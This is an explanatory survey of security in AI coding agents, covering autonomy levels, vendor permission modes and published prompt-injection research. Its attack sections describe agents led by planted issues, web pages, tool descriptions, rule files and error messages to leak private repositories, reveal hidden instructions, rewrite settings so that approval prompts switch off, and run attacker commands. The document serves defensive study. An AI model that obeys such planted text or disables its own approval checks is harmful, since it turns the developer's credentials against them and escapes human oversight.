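# Autonomy and security in AI coding environments: isolation, input validation and open problems

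## What is a coding agent, and what can it touch?

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task in a loop. It reads the project's files, calls tools such as the command line, reads the results and continues until the task is finished. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Some agents run inside an integrated development environment (IDE), the program in which developers write, run and debug code. Others run in a terminal window. The term "AI IDE", in its broad sense, covers both.

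A coding agent on a developer's machine normally runs under the developer's own user account. Unless something restrains it, it can read, change and send whatever the developer can. This access makes the agent useful but also creates the security problem. Developers get more work from an agent that does not keep stopping for approval, but any step it takes without approval can do damage if the model makes an error or follows an instruction that someone planted in the project.

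Earlier assistants carried less of this risk because they did not act. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) distinguishes three generations: code completion from 2020 to 2022, chat assistants from 2022 to 2024, and since 2024 agents with access to files, a command shell and the web. A completion tool's bad suggestion had no effect until a developer accepted it, but an agent may finish running a bad command before anyone looks at it.

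### One request, step by step

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot run anything itself. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out its requests and enforces permissions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

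When a developer types "fix the failing test", the harness first assembles the context, the block of text that the model reads at one time. It contains the request, descriptions of the available tools, standing guidance from the project and some of the project's files. Most repositories are too large to fit, so the harness has to choose what to include. The harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined did this with plain text search, syntax parsing and file-name patterns. None searched code using vector embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that many document-search systems use.

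The model then returns a tool call, a structured request such as "run this project's tests". The harness checks the request against its permission settings and may show the developer an approval prompt, a dialog asking permission for this one action. It runs the command and adds the output to the context. The output includes a file name and line number, so the model's next tool call reads that file. Further calls edit the file and rerun the test. If the test still fails, the harness adds the new error message to the context and the loop repeats. If it passes, the model writes a closing message and the loop stops. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* uses almost the same task as its worked example.

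One of the eleven systems, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a harness of roughly 100 lines of code built around a single tool, the command shell. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Its developers nevertheless report results on a common benchmark of real bug fixes in the same range as those of products a thousand times its size. These figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so the comparison is loose, but they suggest that an agent needs very few safety controls to complete tasks. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex, by contrast, combines written policy rules, a second model that reviews requests, and a sandbox on three operating systems.

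### What enters the context

After a few turns, the developer's own words may be a small part of what the model is reading. The rest comes from the project and from outside it:

- source files, code comments, configuration and documentation, including those of third-party packages;
- instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or an editor's rules file, which sit in the repository and guide the whole session;
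- issues, meaning the bug reports and requests that people file against a project, which on a public project almost anyone can write;
- web pages that the agent fetches;
- the output of every tool call, including error messages and logs;
- memory, the notes that some agents keep from one session to the next.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, points out that all of this reaches the model as a single sequence of text, with no enforced separation between instructions and data. ("Vibe coding" is the paper's term for development in which plain language is the main interface.) An instruction file and an error message are written for different purposes, but the model receives both in the same form. Through memory, text from one session can also affect the model's work in a later one.

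Some products limit the outside content that an agent reads. By default, Codex answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says in *Agent approvals & security* that this reduces exposure to planted instructions, but it still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

### What the agent can reach

The shell matters most. Microsoft describes the terminal tool as one of the most frequently used, and the agent needs it for routine work such as installing dependencies, building the project and running tests. It gives the agent access to nearly everything else on the machine, because each command can start other programs, and running a test runs whatever code the test contains.

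Through the shell and file tools, the agent can reach files inside and outside the project, as well as credentials stored on the developer's machine, such as cloud access keys. It can also reach the network. The risks depend on the setup. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex supplies secrets only while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts. For a local container in which the user has switched off the agent's own sandbox, OpenAI warns that a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

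Add-ons extend what a coding agent can do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from November 2024, is a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Maloyan and Namiot list three things that a program called an MCP server can provide: resources (read-only data, such as a database), prompts (reusable instruction templates) and tools (functions that the model can call). A connected server therefore adds both text that the model reads and actions that it can take. Barbaste and colleagues found that eight of their eleven systems support MCP and nine support skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular job.

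VS Code's agents can also operate a web browser to test an application. On macOS and Windows, local Copilot sessions can control other desktop programs as well, though this feature is off by default. An agent with enough authority can also act beyond the developer's machine, including on the build pipelines, which automatically compile, test and release software. It can propose changes to shared code, edit the pipeline's configuration and deploy to the servers that customers use.

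### Six levels of autonomy

How much of this an agent may do without human approval varies widely. Jha and colleagues sort the possibilities into six levels, modelled partly on the levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the agent does | What the human still approves |
|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines in the open file | Every suggestion, before it goes in |
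| L1, guided generation | Writes code fragments in answer to a prompt | Whether to copy each fragment into the project |
| L2, multi-file editing | Reads the repository and proposes edits across files | Each set of changes, as a line-by-line comparison |
| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands, tests, package installs and external tools | Individual commands or risky steps, while supervising |
| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, implements, tests and submits changes | The finished outcome, such as a proposed change to the shared code |
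| L5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvement work on its own | The policies that govern the agent, and exceptions |

Two of these steps change the security risks. At L3 the agent starts to run things, so a flaw can directly affect the developer's machine or a build server. At L4 the human reviews only the outcome, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it.

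A level describes how someone uses a tool, not the tool itself. In the failing-test example, a developer who asks for a proposed edit, reads it and runs the test by hand is working at L2. If the same agent runs the test itself and stops before risky commands, the developer is working at L3. If it works unattended on a cloud server and delivers a finished change the next morning, that is L4, possibly with the same model and harness. Calling a product "secure" therefore means little without stating the level at which people use it.

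### Terms for attacks and defences

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text that the agent reads while working, and the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's machine, only the ability to write somewhere the agent will later read. For instance, a stranger who files an issue about the failing test could include a passage that steers the agent towards some other action.

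A trust boundary is a point where one component relies on data or actions from another. Jha and colleagues identify five in these systems: between human and agent, agent and model, agent and tool, local machine and cloud, and agent and the wider ecosystem of packages and plugins. A planted instruction typically enters when the harness passes context to the model and does harm when the agent calls a tool, so one attack can cross several boundaries.

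A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, these limits also apply to every program that a command starts, including version control, package managers and test runners. This is essential for the failing test, because someone who approves the command "run the tests" learns little about what the test code will do. In VS Code, the sandbox restricts terminal commands but does not cover every other tool.

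A probabilistic defence depends on a model's judgement, so it sometimes fails. Examples include training a model to ignore planted instructions and using a second model to detect them. One reason both are particularly hard in software projects, according to Jha and colleagues, is that documentation is full of legitimate instructions, such as the commands for installing a package. This blurs the line between instruction and data even in text with no planted instructions.

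A deterministic defence is enforced by ordinary code, so text that misleads the model cannot change the defence's verdict on a given action. Codex's default sandbox, for example, makes the folder that holds a project's version history read-only. Deterministic defences can still give the wrong verdict. VS Code uses written rules to decide which terminal commands may run without approval. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes this as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because the software that splits a command line into parts can miss some of them, and an obfuscated command can evade a rule's pattern.

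### Permission modes in late 2026

Products let users choose how much autonomy an agent has by selecting a mode. Microsoft, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions guide) describe the main modes as follows.

| Product | Mode | What runs without a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Reading files |
| Claude Code | acceptEdits | Also file edits and common file commands within the project |
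| Claude Code | auto | Everything that a second model does not block |
| Claude Code | bypassPermissions | Nearly everything |
| Copilot in VS Code | Manual permissions | What the user's settings allow, by default common read-only commands |
| Copilot in VS Code | Assisted permissions | Calls that a model acting as judge approves |
| Copilot in VS Code | Allow all | All tool calls |
| Codex | Ask for approval | Reading, editing and routine commands within the workspace, without internet access |
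| Codex | Auto-review | The same, plus wider access where a reviewing model approves it |
| Codex | Full access | Everything, including network use and edits anywhere on the machine |

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores and proposes a plan but does not edit until the user approves it. Another mode, for automated scripts, permits only tools listed in advance. VS Code offers Autopilot, which approves all tool calls, retries after errors and itself answers questions that would otherwise block its work.

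The three products have different default safeguards. Codex runs the agent in a sandbox, where it works freely inside the workspace and a human decides on requests to go outside it. VS Code uses approval prompts, with rules that exempt harmless-looking commands. Claude Code now starts in auto mode, in which a permission classifier, itself a model, allows or blocks tool calls in place of the developer. In September 2026 auto mode was the default only on some subscription plans, but by late November Anthropic had made it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic recommends a sandbox as an extra layer but does not require one, and cautions that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

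Approval prompts and isolation are separate controls in all three products. In VS Code, a user can turn off every approval prompt and keep the terminal sandbox on. In Codex, handing approval requests to a reviewing model does not change the sandbox. Users therefore can't tell from a mode's name alone how much damage an agent could do. Claude Code also ignores a project's own settings file if it selects auto mode or bypassPermissions, which stops a downloaded repository from raising the autonomy of the agent that opens it.

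The menus change quickly. GitHub (2026) listed VS Code's levels as Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot in its notes on the March and early April releases. By November, VS Code had dropped the first two names, made Autopilot a mode of working for Copilot sessions, and added the model-judged level. These newer modes also fit the six-level scale poorly. A developer who runs Claude Code in auto mode may be sitting in front of the session, as at L3, but, as at L4, no human approves the individual steps.

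## Why does greater autonomy conflict with security?

The argument that autonomy and security conflict has four premises:

1. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, and nothing enforces a separation between them.
2. A coding agent has to read text that strangers wrote.
3. The agent holds the developer's authority, so anyone who steers the agent can use that authority.
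4. Autonomy removes the checks between what the agent reads and what it does.

If all four premises are true, a stranger may have chosen any step that an agent takes unchecked. Each premise can be disputed, though, and the most important objection is that better models might make the single sequence of text harmless.

### One sequence of text

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. Websites query their databases in a language called SQL, and many sites used to paste whatever a visitor typed straight into the query. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL could change what the query did. Developers solved this problem, called SQL injection, with parameterised queries. The database works out the structure of the query first, with a gap for the visitor's text, and only then fills the gap, so it can only treat the text as a value.

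In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because the two have the same underlying problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that the comparison can mislead. A database engine treats commands and values differently, which gave engineers a distinction to enforce, whereas a language model only predicts what text comes next. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

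A related reason, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), is that natural language lacks the formal grammar that lets software tell code from data in SQL. The paper also cites measurements in which current models did not usably separate the two, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably fixed this. Developers can mark untrusted text with delimiters, role labels or a written warning, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. The survey's suggestions for a stronger boundary include blocks of data that the model cannot execute and attention mechanisms (the part of a model that relates pieces of text to each other) that account for where text came from.

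*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that current types of model cannot fully prevent prompt injection. The proof combines three results. First, once a model has turned instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation, it cannot reliably tell where each piece of text came from. Second, untrusted text enters the computation that determines the model's actions. Third, training on a finite number of examples cannot guarantee the same behaviour across the endless ways to reword an attack.

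The proof covers only architectures without an enforced separation, so it might not apply to a new design. It also shows only that the models it covers can't be perfect, and a failure rate of one in a billion would be as consistent with it as one in two. The premise seems true of current models, but how much it matters depends on how often they fail.

### Could better models make it harmless?

Like AI coding agents, human developers read bug reports from strangers and have no separate channel for instructions, yet they rarely hand over their employer's secrets because a stranger asked for them. A model with equally good judgement might not need an enforced boundary, which is one reason for optimism.

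Models differ in how well they resist indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition against 13 models in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The models date from 2025, so the exact figures are already old. The weak relationship between capability and robustness may be a more lasting finding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the most vulnerable model tested, so a model that writes better code is not necessarily harder for an attacker to steer.

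Identifying the source of every word in a model's input would not be enough to determine which instructions it should follow, because coding work often involves following a stranger's instructions. A developer who says "fix the bug in this issue" wants the agent to carry out the issue's steps for reproducing the bug. The model still has to judge whether each instruction serves the developer's request.

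The second difficulty is that text can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. Jha and colleagues use the term "context poisoning" for planted material that the agent accepts as fact. For example, the agent may copy a plausible but insecure code sample throughout a project.

### Low rates and many attempts

Better training can lower the chance that any one attack works, but an attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once. Whether the result is safe enough therefore depends on the number of attempts. Willison is scornful of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

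Suppose that an attack works 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the competition, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. If a more robust model cuts the success rate to 0.05%, that chance falls to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% over 2,000 attempts. An agent that works unattended all night can read far more than one that waits for its developer, and so can encounter more attacks. Some of the gain from a more robust model can therefore disappear as people give it more to do.

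The calculation is valid only if attempts are independent. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that every attack works one time in 200, or that one attack in 200 works every time and the others never work. In the second case, someone who picks an attack at random and repeats it 200 times still has only a 0.5% chance of success, while someone who already knows which attack works succeeds at the first attempt. The calculation can therefore overstate the danger from blind repetition and understate the danger from an attacker who learns which attacks work.

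A separate 0.5% risk for each developer would not capture the way failures cluster. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to several model families. Thousands of developers may use the same model, so a text that works against one of them may work against many others in the same week.

The 0.5% figure may also not be the right starting point. Participants in the competition could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn rather than an estimate of real-world frequency. On the other hand, the results exclude hijacks that the user could have noticed in 34 of the 41 scenarios, where the agent's final reply had to meet set criteria that always included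 hiding the attack. The calculation also counts 200 attacks rather than 200 tasks. Most of what an agent reads is harmless, and a developer who works only on private code may go a long time without encountering a planted instruction.

### Strangers' text and the developer's authority

An organisation can keep some untrusted text away from an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical internal coding agent whose operators filter everything it reads by author and have people review material the filter wrongly blocks. This could suit a company that writes most of its own code, but most projects depend on packages written by outsiders, and the maintainer of a public project has to respond to issues filed by strangers.

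This text is dangerous because of the authority of the agent that reads it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into misusing its authority by someone with less authority. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes a case at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named a billing file in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

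Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not keep them apart. His solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write debugging output there.

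A coding agent may read an issue written by a stranger, but any command it runs as a result uses the developer's credentials. A valid credential may let an agent into a system, but, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, it does not establish which actions anyone has authorised.

The old cure of matching authority to the purpose of each operation is hard to apply to language models, which is why David C calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. Each write in the compiler's code either recorded statistics or produced debugging output, so its programmers could attach the right authority to each. In a model, the developer's request and the stranger's text feed into the same prediction, and no line of code marks which of them led to a particular tool call.

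David C passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. On a public project, an agent that had read a stranger's issue could still propose a fix, as any outsider can, but it could not read the company's private code or use its deployment keys. In a private codebase, where a stranger has no rights, it would have to stop work.

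A less drastic answer is to give the agent only part of the developer's authority, such as access to a single repository. This reduces the damage an attacker can do, and a coding agent doesn't need every credential on the machine. But it needs some authority to be useful, and an attacker who steers it can use whatever authority it has.

### The GitHub case

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how this can happen without anyone breaking an access rule. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test with the model Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application. An MCP server connected the application to an account on GitHub, a site that hosts code repositories. The researchers had set up the account for the demonstration, with a public repository containing a simple Pac-Man game and several private ones. The attack went as follows:

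1. The attacker filed an issue on the public repository, which GitHub lets anyone do.
2. The owner asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent fetched the issues, one of which contained planted instructions.
4. The agent read the owner's private repositories, as the owner's credentials allowed.
5. The agent opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository and included the private information in it. The credentials allowed this too.

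Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

Invariant Labs say that the MCP server's code was not at fault, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. The tools worked as described, and a check that examined each action separately would have found an authorised read followed by an authorised pull request. Jha and colleagues point out that the harm came from the flow between these actions, as data moved from a private source to a public destination under the influence of untrusted text.

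By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm individual tool calls. A user who read each request carefully might have noticed private details in the pull request. But Invariant Labs observe that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the agent.

They propose a rule in ordinary code that limits the agent to one repository per session. This would have blocked the fourth step, but it would also prevent an agent from fixing an application together with a library it uses if the two are in separate repositories. The test shows that such an attack is possible with trusted tools, a harmless request and a model that was new at the time. The test had no real victim and does not show how often such attacks happen.

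### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Three weeks later, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a planted instruction to collect private data and send it to the attacker. The GitHub server supplied all three in a single tool. When researchers report such attacks, vendors usually block the route by which data leaves. They can't do this for users who connect tools from several sources, so Willison advises those users to avoid the combination.

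The trifecta concerns only the theft of data. A planted instruction that makes an agent delete files or insert a backdoor does not need to send anything out. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, builds on Willison's idea and covers these cases as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

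- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable means of validation.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the inclusion of state changes in Meta's rule. He later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, because an agent that reads hostile text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without access to private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to the principle of least privilege and warns that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

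Ordinary coding work has all three properties. To fix a failing test, an agent may read an error message from an outside package (A), work in a private repository on a machine that holds credentials (B), and edit files or download a new version of the package (C). Removing any one of them has a cost:

| Property removed | How the agent would work | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy inputs | It reads only material from trusted authors | Help with public issues, web pages and unfamiliar packages |
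| B, sensitive systems or private data | It works in an environment without private code or credentials | Help with private projects and tests against real services |
| C, changes of state and external communication | It reads and proposes, and a human carries out the changes | Unattended editing, installation and delivery |

The first row could suit an internal tool, and the second could suit work on open-source software. Meta also allows an agent to switch partway through a session. For example, it might search the web without access to internal systems, then gain that access once its external communication is off. But for a developer who wants help with a private project that uses outside packages, the remaining option is often to supervise the agent, and greater autonomy removes that supervision.

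### What is at stake at each level

Jha and colleagues rate the worst-case consequence of 21 threats at each level of autonomy. A suggestion-level consequence stays in a suggestion that a human must accept. At repository level, the flaw is in the codebase but has not run. At execution level it runs on a developer's machine or a build server, and at production level it reaches shared infrastructure or users. Five of the threats show the pattern:

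| Threat | L0 and L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 and L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Suggestion | Repository | Execution | Production |
| Confused deputy and excessive privilege | Not applicable | Repository | Execution | Production |
| Invented package names that attackers register | Suggestion | Repository | Execution | Production |
| Code that is insecure by default | Suggestion | Repository | Repository | Production |
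| Backdoors from poisoned training data | Suggestion | Repository | Repository | Production |

The authors assigned these ratings themselves, based on the studies they surveyed. The ratings don't measure how likely each outcome is, and they follow partly from how the levels are defined.

Threats that turn text into action, such as prompt injection, become more serious as soon as the agent can run commands. Threats that produce bad code keep the same rating until L4, where nobody reviews each change before it goes out. A team moving from L2 to L3 therefore needs to worry most about what its agent reads, and at L4 it must also worry about ordinary bad code.

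The ratings assume that human checks at lower autonomy levels provide some security. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that developers who face repeated approval requests may start to approve risky actions without reviewing them. A session nominally at L3 may then be no safer than one without approvals, so greater autonomy sometimes reduces security less than it appears to.

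### Is the trade-off fixed?

The argument so far treats a check as a pause in which a person decides. Ordinary code can enforce many limits without asking anyone, and a developer can then leave the agent alone for longer at the same risk. NVIDIA recommends a boundary with four tiers:

- company-wide rules block access to critical files outside the project, whatever the user approves;
- the agent reads and writes freely inside the project, except for configuration files;
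- specific exceptions allow what particular tasks need, such as reading one key;
- the system refuses everything else unless the user approves that particular case.

Most of the work on a failing test happens inside the project, so under these rules the agent rarely has to ask for permission. Developers may also read requests more carefully when they see fewer of them. Researchers have begun to measure how much autonomy agents gain from such a boundary.

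However, the boundary has to restrict the actions that cause the harm. Limits on local files would not have prevented the GitHub leak, because the agent used valid credentials to misuse a remote service. Limiting the agent to one repository per session would have prevented the leak without requiring any approval prompts.

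## How do attackers steer coding agents, and how often do they succeed?

Published success rates for attacks on coding agents range from under 1% to almost 100%. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, but much of it depends on where the agent encounters the hostile text. The agent treats an instruction file as guidance to follow, reads documentation as background, and relies on error messages to work out what to fix next.

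### Where hostile text comes in

An attacker needs a place that they can write to and that the agent has a reason to read. Ordinary software work offers several.

| Route | Why the agent reads it | Who can write there | Trust boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | The harness loads them as guidance for the session | Contributors to the repository, or authors of a template the developer copies | Agent and wider ecosystem |
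| Source files, file names and package metadata | It has to find its way around the project and its dependencies | Authors of any package the project uses | Agent and wider ecosystem |
| Issues and pull requests | The developer asks it to fix or sort them | On a public project, almost anyone | Agent and tool |
| Web pages | It looks up documentation or an unfamiliar error | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | Agent and tool |
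| MCP tool descriptions | The model needs them to choose a tool | Whoever runs the MCP server | Agent and wider ecosystem |
| Tool results | Its next step depends on them | Whoever controls the tool or the data it returns | Agent and tool |

The harness then puts the text into the context, where it crosses a second boundary, between agent and model.

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) traced these routes in eight widely used coding agents. They withheld the agents' names while vendors dealt with the findings. Every agent was open to at least one route. All eight loaded instruction files from the project, and seven did so without telling the user. Three sent the model any file the developer had open. Three included a listing of the project's folders in every request to the model, so a file's name could carry an instruction even if nobody opened the file. A developer could bring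 in such a name without noticing by adding a third-party module to a harmless project.

Maloyan and Namiot separate attackers who can only place content, such as an issue or a web page, from those who can also publish tools. Attackers who only place content need little more than an account on a hosting site. Those who publish tools must persuade a developer to connect the attacker's server, but after that the tool's description enters the context without further action.

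Some projects also run agents in build pipelines to label and answer new issues with no developer present, often with access to the project's secrets. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, in which an issue's title could lead the agent to print secrets into the pipeline's logs.

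### From a web page to a running command

Planted text can do damage only if it gets past the limits the harness sets. Lee and colleagues intercepted the messages between each agent and its model and studied the agents' code where they could. They then combined weaknesses into complete attacks that needed no approval from the user. They could run arbitrary commands in five agents, and in four they could steal files from anywhere on the machine.

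In one attack, text on a web page that the agent fetched led it to rewrite a settings file. The agent could do this without permission because the file was inside the project. The new setting switched off approval prompts, and the agent then ran the attacker's command. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw of the same type in GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft patched in August 2025. It was one of more than 30 flaws that researchers published under the name IDEsaster.

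In a second agent, an issue led the model to read a credential and put it in the URL of an image inside a diagram. When the editor rendered the diagram, it sent the credential to the attacker's server. In a third harness, the model labeled commands as needing approval or not, and text in a file name was enough to make it label a command as not needing approval.

These results show that complete attacks existed, but they don't include success rates. Vendors can also patch individual flaws, so a result from 2025 may not hold for a current version. By the time of the paper, two of the 15 issues it lists had led to fixes with CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. Vendors dismissed some other reports as intended behaviour, largely because the user starts the attack by asking the agent to read something. Lee and colleagues reply that searching the web and copying a repository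 are normal parts of the job. Their objection is strong, since an agent that is safe only when its user avoids unfamiliar text can't do much of the work vendors sell it for.

### Poisoned tools

Tool poisoning hides instructions in a tool's description. These instructions can take effect before the agent calls the tool, because the description is already in the agent's context. In a "rug pull", the server's operator can also replace a harmless description with a malicious one after the developer has approved it.

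Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, tested six products: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. They assumed that the developer had already connected a malicious server. Their attack had two phases:

1. In reconnaissance, the attacker's tool asked for hidden parts of the agent's own context as one of its parameters. Models that refuse a direct request for such text often supplied it when filling in a form. This gave the attacker the agent's standing instructions and the details of its built-in tools. It recovered more than the rival methods did on 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model.
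2. In exploitation, the tool's description persuaded the agent to call the tool, and the tool's result then told the agent to run a command. The researchers put the harmful instruction in the result because they found that models often give results more weight than descriptions.

Xie and colleagues obtained code execution at least once on every combination they tested in the second phase, but not necessarily on every attempt.

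Huang and colleagues tested four poisoned tools on seven programs that connect to MCP servers, using versions from November 2025. One tool was presented as a calculator, but its description contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents as an extra parameter. The other three were designed to record all of the user's tool calls, to show a link with a misleading label, and to download and run a script.

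| Program | Reading private files | Recording tool use | Misleading link | Running a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

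Huang and colleagues rank Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure. The grades alone don't justify Cline's rank, since it ran the remote script while Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI had no unsafe results. Its rank is based partly on clear warnings, visible parameters and good logs, which help a user who is paying attention.

A program can also earn a "safe" grade for reasons other than its own defenses. The two terminal programs passed the link test because a terminal could not display that type of link. In other cases the model refused, and the program around it had no check. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue all used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cline used it alongside a second model. None of the seven programs systematically scanned tool descriptions when a server registered them. A user who switches models might therefore lose protection that seemed to come from the program.

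### Planted instruction files

The best-known success rates come from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which planted instructions in files of coding rules. Developers often copy such files from public collections, the most popular of which had over 33,000 stars on GitHub. The study took five rule files from that collection, matched each to a real codebase, and added one of 314 attacks at a time. The attacks covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods. The agent's task was always to refactor the code according to the rules.

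The tests used versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot from mid-2025 with approval prompts switched off. On one TypeScript project, the researchers compared five combinations:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
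| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Of the two named models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the more vulnerable in Cursor but the less vulnerable in Copilot. The attack success rate therefore depends on the combination of model and harness.

Across all five projects, Cursor with automatic model choice ran the attacker's commands in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests. Success by objective is listed below, with some attacks counted towards more than one objective.

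| Attacker's objective | Attacks per project | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining initial access | 3 | 93.3% |
| Exploring the system | 56 | 91.1% |
| Disrupting or destroying | 20 | 83.0% |
| Communicating with an outside controller | 17 | 80.0% |
| Collecting data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Executing code | 30 | 75.3% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 38 | 71.5% |
| Obtaining credentials | 39 | 68.2% |
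| Evading defences | 113 | 67.6% |
| Keeping long-term access | 37 | 62.7% |
| Sending data out | 9 | 55.6% |

Exploring a system may have succeeded so often because it looks much like normal development work. The top and bottom rows are based on few attacks, so they are less reliable than the rest.

Liu and colleagues' totals come from running each test once and counting a success whenever the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's intent, even if the command didn't achieve its aim. When they checked a random sample by hand, 89.6% of the successes had fully carried out the intended action. Success also depended heavily on how the planted text presented its request. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, the standard wording worked 15 times, while one variant worked once and another never worked. The developer's own request mattered much less, with 15 to 19 successes for each of five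 requests.

Switching approval prompts back on would have stopped some of these commands. But the researchers also tried to get the agent to write the harmful command into the project's source code, and in 88.2% of 314 tests the resulting file contained it. The command would then run the next time the developer started the program, without triggering an approval prompt.

These results are for 2025 models and products. None of the later studies repeats the experiment, so they can't show whether Cursor or Copilot has become safer against planted instruction files.

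### Error messages from someone else's service

An agent can avoid unknown rule files, but it has to read a program's output to debug it. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controls a live part of the software, such as a backend service that another team maintains. The service answers the agent's request with an error and harmful "repair" advice. The service is entitled to report its own failures but not to change permissions on the developer's files or collect the developer's keys, and the agent may fail to make that distinction.

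The researchers built a small to-do application in four programming languages and tried ten attacks with five models, running each combination of language, attack and model 15 times. In a simple research harness, the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 runs (94.8%). The models were GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-coder and Codestral-2508, which are smaller or older than the strongest models available in October 2026.

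Fu and colleagues then gave agents the same harmful text in three places. Each task included an instruction to look in the relevant place, so the model always saw the text.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log about the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned in response to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

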